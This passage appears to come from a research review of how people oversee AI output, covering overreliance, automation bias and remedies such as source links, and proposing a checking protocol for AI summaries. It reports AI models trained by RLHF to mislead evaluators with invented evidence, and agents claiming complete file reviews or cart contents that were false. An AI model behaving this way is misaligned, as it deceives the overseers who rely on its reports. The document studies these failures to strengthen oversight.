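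Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that raters reward confidence for its own sake. But a model trained on such ratings could learn to sound confident either way. Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, which made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. That counts against the idea that simpler prose always hides errors better.

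Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and they could see both the passage and the model's argument. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

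| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers that people judged correct in similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Answers that chatbot users preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers after the models were trained, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't making less effort. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. A reviewer who has only a few minutes for a 40-page report is in a similar position.

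Smooth prose can explain only some of these results. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented, but its programs became harder to read. The students fell back on running a few simple tests, which many wrong programs passed. So the training seems to have favoured whatever got past the reviewers' usual checks, whether or not it was polished.

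Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, small and old by today's standards, so we can infer little about current systems from their rates. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 ratings, GPT and Claude summaries scored higher than human ones for coherence but lower for faithfulness. You would expect this pattern from models trained on what readers like, but the ratings don't show that the training caused it.

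### An AI's report on its own work

A summary is a weaker basis for oversight when the AI is describing its own work, because the same lapse can affect both the work and the summary. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, on reviews that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the final reports on those incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Between 40% and 65% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Those runs were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file.

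The test scenarios may have been harder than everyday tasks. Still, a manager who reads "I have reviewed all the files" can't tell from the wording whether it's true.

More detail about what the agent did doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, people supervised the agent through a running log of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another case, a person wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added all three to the cart. The person believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two items.

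The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident with the display that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates could be far off, but it comes closer than the other studies to testing oversight by summary.

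### Reviewers with the evidence in view

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the best large experiment on how well people notice errors. It showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table, on the same screen, was a single figure supposedly from an AI, and people had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so they could control the errors.

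| Error in the suggested figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A typing mistake, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

Participants didn't have to open any sources, so these rates measure only the second step, noticing the error. If reviewers opened one source in five and then did equally well, they would catch about 16% of the typing mistakes and 6% of the definition errors. The missing line about testing is probably more like a definition error, because a reader has to understand why it matters as well as compare two figures. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people missed because of the AI and how many they missed because the tables were difficult.

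A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones also made no difference to how well people caught later errors, so early mistakes don't seem to make reviewers more careful.

Some people had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, which is consistent with avoiding effort. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures, though a fuller statistical model found no difference in accuracy. The paper's abstract still presents the drop in rejections as harmful.

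People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed more scepticism in a survey a week earlier were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so we can't conclude that making people more sceptical would improve their reviews.

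Doctors who use AI scribes are better placed than most reviewers to check a summary, because they attended the consultation. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, GPs reported that they reviewed and adjusted nearly every AI summary. Almost all of them said the summaries got the physical examination wrong, which they could tell because they had examined the patient. A doctor who reads the note a year later has no memory of the examination to check it against.

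Researchers know more about how clinicians rate summaries of patient records than about what happens to the patients. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters gave the AI's summary a higher average score than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less important information. One AI summary claimed that doctors had changed a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A rater checked the full record and found that they had raised the dose because the patient tolerated it well. The AI's explanation was medically plausible, so someone who read only the summary would have had little reason to question it.

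Some older evidence suggests that summaries can stand in for records. Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013), in *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, asked 21 clinicians key questions about two cancer patients. Answers based on computer-generated summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy from answers based on the official records. But the system that generated the summaries used data already extracted from the records, and 21 clinicians are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a recent review, found that AI record summaries have less evidence of better outcomes than AI scribes do, and warned that a fluent summary can leave out an allergy.

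### When output grows faster than reviewers can read

Reviewers at work also have to keep up with AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

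| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. By these figures, pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but those that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

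Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't measure how closely they looked. The study also found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects. Much of the lost review may not have been worth doing, or the problems may take longer to appear. The study covers review of code, not summaries, at a single company that had embraced AI.

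Other studies of code have mixed results on whether people check AI work less. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more review rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but slightly more comments on AI-written changes. These results are compatible if people carefully check the AI work they review but leave much AI work unreviewed.

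The proportions are far more extreme at the companies that build the most advanced AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's reporting implies that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that staff review about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. AI agents also summarise and filter the results of tests on new models. Such filtering can be a sensible use of limited staff time if the monitors flag the right cases, but staff who read only those cases learn little about what the monitors miss.

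### When AI help improves review

AI can also help reviewers find more flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of particular aspects of a text. Some people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model that had access to the text. In some of the summaries, the writer had deliberately included a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them.

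People who had the model's help weren't simply accepting its suggestions. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid with help (71%) as without (73%). Most of the model's criticisms were about points the summary left out, which a reader can't detect from the summary alone, so the help came from a second reading of the source. Even so, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

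More recent results suggest that this depends on what the AI reviewer can compare the work with. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that people write for AI agents. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human reviewers' comments but only 5.4% of the AI's. Three AI reviewers given the same changes raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised, by a strict standard that required the same point with a supporting quotation. A model can find what is missing from a summary by comparing it with the source, but an instruction file has no source, so the reviewer has to know what ought to be there.

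The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) was also good at checking against a source. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examined draft financial statements with planted errors and could look up the original figures one line at a time. With one lookup per draft it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. It noticed every error on the lines it checked, so only the number of lookups limited it. People are much worse at noticing errors, though comparing two numbers is about the easiest kind of checking.

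In medicine, AI advice often helps more than it harms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's opinion in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%, and improvements were more common. The overall harm was small mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or 10%, pathologists adopted the AI's wrong opinion in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm.

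Results for language models are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2026 trial in which AI help improved diagnosis. In a third experiment, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

### Telling the explanations apart

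People may miss errors in AI work for reasons other than polish, anchoring and satisficing. Researchers who study aircraft cockpits and hospitals have long described automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished this bias from complacency, or general reliance on an automated system, and explained both by how people divide their attention. On this view, a reviewer might also fail to check a badly written AI summary. Reviewers may instead trust any writer with a good record, whether machine or colleague, or they may be short of time.

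The existing evidence doesn't settle this question. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which pathologists gave their own estimate before seeing an AI's. In 38 of them (about 7%), wrong AI advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct judgement about whether a value was above or below 25%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The AI's advice was a bare number with no prose to polish, so this was close to pure automation bias, though the pathologists could also have been anchoring on the number.

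Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered people's belief in headlines, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for machines. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 software practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human code, but they described largely the same kinds of checks for both. If their accounts are accurate, lower trust doesn't automatically lead to more checking.

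An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people a summary of a report and having them make a decision based on the report, which they could open with one click. The summary would always omit the same crucial point. Researchers would randomly vary four things: whether the prose was plain or polished, whether the label named a human or an AI as the writer, whether that writer's stated error rate was low or high, and whether people had five minutes or 30.

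| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Polish | Fewer people open the report when the summary is polished, whoever supposedly wrote it |
| Automation bias | Fewer people open it under the AI label, even with the same text and the same error rate |
| Trust in the writer | Fewer people open it when the error rate is low, to the same extent for humans and AI |
| Time pressure | Many more people open it when they have 30 minutes, and the other differences shrink |

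Several of these could be true at once, and varying the conditions independently would show how much each contributes. Each comparison would use everyone in the experiment, half in one condition and half in the other. With about 590 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who open the report. Only about 150 of them would open it, too few to compare how well different groups notice the missing point. The experiment proposed earlier, in which everyone opens the whole report, would be better for that.

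## What makes readers check the source?

Among remedies for trusting AI answers too much, links to sources have the best evidence, but their benefit is modest, partly because most people don't click them. Several other remedies make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a remedy helps people who have read an AI summary find something important in the source that the summary left out, so advice for that situation is partly guesswork.

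### Less reliance or better reliance

A warning can reduce overreliance simply by making people suspicious of everything an AI writes. If they then reject right answers as readily as wrong ones, their judgement hasn't improved.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both kinds of mistake. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half the advice was bad. Some people saw it unchanged. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the information, coloured the words the model had been less sure of, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

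The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

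Colouring the uncertain words made people 18 points less likely to follow wrong advice, but also 14 points less likely to follow right advice. Mostly, people relied on the AI less overall. Spatharioti and colleagues got a stronger result from highlighting, perhaps because their participants could ask the AI again.

The reminder did best, and it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04). But that result was one of 36 comparisons in the same set, and the reminder did not clearly help on the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

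Removing the final answer worked badly on the jars, because people relied on the AI much less and did not distinguish good advice from bad. People who saw the unchanged advice moved more than halfway towards it 80% of the time when it was good and 61% of the time when it was bad. People who had to do the last step themselves moved that far 45% of the time, whether the advice was good or bad.

The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so anyone who doubted the advice could only fall back on their own first answer. A reader who has the source can check it. Even indiscriminate doubt might lead her to open more sources and catch more errors, but she would spend more time reading. The fair comparison is therefore with a reader who opens the same number of sources at random.

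### Links, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links and explanations affect how much people trust an AI. They gave 308 people in the United States eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer included a paragraph of explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

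| What came with the AI's answer | People who were correct when the AI was right | People who were correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

The scores in the last column are far below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

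Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, while links made them more likely to reject its wrong answers. Links also increased agreement with right answers, though that increase was not statistically significant on its own. Because the effect of links clearly differed between right and wrong answers, they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as rely less on the AI.

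However, adding an explanation to the links can improve results overall. It raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, using both would give better results overall once the AI was right more than 57% of the time. At 90%, people would be correct about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone. This doesn't settle which to use when one wrong answer could be disastrous, because adding an explanation still leads more people to accept wrong answers.

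Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people were correct 37% of the time if they had clicked a link and 24% if they hadn't. They spent about two minutes on questions where they clicked and one minute on those where they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much clicking would help everyone else.

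Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. Some participants wrote that they found an answer more credible just because it had sources. The links in this experiment were genuine and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues suspect that poor ones could make matters worse.

Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud as they answered similar questions with ChatGPT. These people clicked on sources more often than those in the main experiment (64% compared with 26%). The two studies differed in many ways, but people may well check more when someone is watching.

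Contradictions can also alert readers. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could have spotted the problem by comparing the two numbers. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three of the 12 questions, so part of the difference may come from those questions.

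Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help with some invented or distorted claims, but it would not help the operations manager, because "The engineers found the fault and repaired it" contradicts nothing else in her summary. A link beside that sentence might not help her either. It would probably lead to the description of the repair on page 12, which supports the sentence, and she would have no link to page 31 because the summary doesn't mention the tests.

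### Labels and evidence displays

A designer could also put a sign of reliability on the answer itself. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 regular AI users in the United States a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label or percentage showing how confident the chatbot was, some had source icons, some had sources and a sentence about confidence, and some had none of these.

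These indicators had very small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated right answers only 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. They rated answers labelled "high confidence" more accurate than answers labelled "low confidence" by the same 0.15 points, although the researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right.

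Warren and colleagues conclude that sources are necessary but not sufficient. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on interviews with eight people, all under 30. Some of them said checking sources was too much effort. The experiment doesn't show whether sources lead people to check, because nobody in it could click the icons.

The interviews also showed how confidence labels could backfire. People disagreed about what "85% confident" meant, and one said she would assume from a high figure that the chatbot had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Wording matched to the model's confidence has the same problem, because a reader may take "sure" to mean that someone or something has already checked.

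In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, and 14 people said they always did. The 95% figure is hard to reconcile with the 1% of visits on which Google users clicked a source in a summary. Respondents may be overstating how much they check. But their most common method was to look for more information online, which would not show up in counts of clicks on an AI's own links.

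Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect from a panel showing how many of a text's claims had support, such as "5/5 claims verified". With this panel, people rated true summaries 8.08 out of 10 and false ones 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points, compared with 1.66 points under a "Made with AI" banner. The false summary shown with the panel was always about matcha, while the true ones were about silk or quantum computing, so the subject may account for some of the gap.

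A more serious problem is that the researchers had set the display to be right every time. They tested their real scoring system separately on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model judged wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, the system scored the right one higher only 53.5% of the time, a result consistent with chance. On the 150 questions about established facts, the average score was in the range the researchers treat as highly trustworthy, although 38 of the answers were wrong. Scoring each answer also took 17 to 26 seconds.

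The display shows that people will follow a strong signal about whether a text has support. This helps if the signal is accurate, but it doesn't make readers check the source themselves, because they can rely on the display's rating instead. The display also covers only the claims in the summary, so it misses anything the summary leaves out. An accurate system could give the manager's summary a perfect score, because the report supports every sentence in it.

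### Harder-to-read text

If smooth text makes people less careful, hard-to-read text might make them more careful. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, pale grey italic font. The researchers argued that the feeling of difficulty prompts people to question their first answer.

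The finding became well known, and it suggested a very easy remedy. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The paper also looked for groups or settings in which a hard-to-read font might help, such as people with higher cognitive ability, and found none. The fonts slowed people down slightly without improving their answers.

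So there is little reason to expect a hard-to-read summary to make readers more careful. People tend to believe hard-to-read statements less, so they might trust the summary's true and false claims alike less. They would also lose the benefits of clear prose, which helped Markowitz's readers understand the research.

Unlike someone solving a puzzle, who can only think harder, a reader struggling with a summary could open the source. Meyer and colleagues didn't test whether difficulty makes people do that. But a reader who finds the summary tiresome may expect the 40-page report to be worse and give up on both.

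### Considering the opposite

The classic remedy for anchoring is to make people think of reasons why the first account might be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tended to be more convinced by the study that supported their view. Telling them to be as objective as possible made little difference, but they were less biased when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

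In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price that was either too high or too low. The price affected the experts' valuations less when the researchers first asked them why that price might be wrong.

The technique comes from the disputed theory of selective accessibility, but it could work even if that theory is wrong. It takes perhaps a minute of thought.

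Finding objections is harder for readers of summaries than it was for the car experts, who could look at the car and think of reasons why a price was too high, such as rust. The manager can't think of the sentence on page 31 because she has never read it. She can still ask what the report would contain if it were unsafe to restart the sites, and then look for failed tests, missing tests or a warning from an engineer. The question mainly helps her decide what to search for, so she has to ask it while the report is open.

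People can also try to resist an anchor by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's, but this gives only partial protection. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, yet those who then saw unchanged advice switched to wrong answers on the logic questions 56% of the time. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimates first, and wrong AI advice still led them to abandon some correct judgements. Neither study compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so answering first may still have helped.

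People also didn't always choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after reading the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always known which answer to trust.

To record an independent judgement, someone using a summary would have to read the report first, which removes most of the reason for having a summary. A quicker alternative is to write down beforehand which facts the decision depends on. The manager can write "Has the repair passed its tests at all three sites?" without having read anything, and would then read the summary with a question she chose before seeing it. No experiment here has tested this, and nobody has settled whether people do better with the summary before or after the source.

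### Forced pauses and cheaper checks

People who stop too early might read on if the software made them wait or think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants changed the ingredients of meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw suggestions and explanations straight away. But participants tended to dislike the designs that were best at reducing these errors.

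*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a language model. In this online study, 214 people reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including a 118-word summary of a news article. Each piece came with the AI's plan for writing it. Three of the plans had a planted mistake, which carried over into the text. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan. A second group had to choose the plan's most important step and say what would happen if it failed, and a third did both. The rest just clicked "Proceed".

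People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty texts than people who answered the what-if question, but they did not do significantly better than people who only clicked "Proceed". The second comparison is the one that matters for deciding whether to add the question at all. The abstract nevertheless describes the question as having "most effectively reduced overreliance".

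A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. According to the paper, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question, yet the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. The analysis also reverses the order of all four groups, and it shows people as more accurate on texts with mistakes, when the raw results show them as less accurate. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of inaccurate feedback, and the remedy looks promising. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

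Participants found the what-if question more helpful than the one about assumptions, although it improved their accuracy less. Users' opinions are therefore a poor guide to which pause a company should build into its software. Adding questions didn't noticeably increase the effort people reported, but participants were paid for their time and may have been more patient than someone with 30 reports to approve in a morning.

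The alternative to slowing readers down is to make checking faster. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check, but did little when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much as in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile.

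Results with language models broadly fit this. When people had to finish the sums themselves, they ignored the advice about the jars, and Bo and colleagues suggest this was because using it didn't seem worth the effort. The links that Kim and colleagues tested made checking easier, but readers still had to open a page and find the right passage. Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted the supporting excerpt beside the claim instead. The same paper cites a fact-checking experiment in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button.

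Excerpts, like links, can't show what the summary left out. A second AI that reads the source can help find omissions, as it did in the study by Saunders and colleagues, where most of the model's criticisms were about them. It is one of the few remedies with direct evidence on errors that a reader can't see.

### A protocol for the incident report

The operations manager could combine these remedies as follows.

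| Step | What she does | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before opening the summary, writes down the decision and the facts it depends on | Untested. Answering first gives only partial protection |
| 2 | Reads the summary and opens the passage behind each claim she is relying on | Links helped people reject wrong answers to short factual questions, but not tested for reports |
| 3 | Searches the report for every fact on her list, whether or not the summary mentions it | Untested |
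| 4 | Gives a second AI the report and the summary, and asks what the summary leaves out that could change her decision | Similar criticisms helped people find more planted flaws, though they still missed over half |
| 5 | Reads the report, looking for anything that would make a restart unsafe | Considering the opposite worked for used cars and studies of the death penalty, but not tested for AI summaries |
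| 6 | Records what she checked, such as "searched for test results" or "read in full" | Untested |

Suppose her list in step 1 includes "tests passed at all three sites". The summary doesn't mention tests, so there is no passage to open in step 2. In step 3 she searches the report for "test" and finds the sentence on page 31. She is also more likely to see why that sentence matters, because she has already written down that she needs results from three sites.

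The search could fail if the engineers wrote "commissioned" or "verified" instead of "tested". Step 4 might then catch the omission, since a language model doesn't need an exact match. But the second AI could also miss it, especially if it is the same model that wrote the summary. If its list of omissions is also well written but incomplete, the manager may feel even more certain that nothing is missing.

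That is why she should still read the report herself in step 5. Reading it takes about 40 minutes, which is minor compared with the consequences of restarting an unsafe site. For a lower-stakes decision, she could stop after step 3, which might take five minutes, or rely on the summary alone. Step 6 matters most in those cases, because a colleague who sees "summary only" knows that someone still needs to read the report.

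Nobody has tested the six steps together. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people read reports with misleading or faithful summaries, could include a group that follows all six. Researchers should measure how many omissions people catch, how long they take and how often they delay a safe restart. If researchers counted only the omissions caught, a protocol that made managers refuse every restart would get a perfect score.
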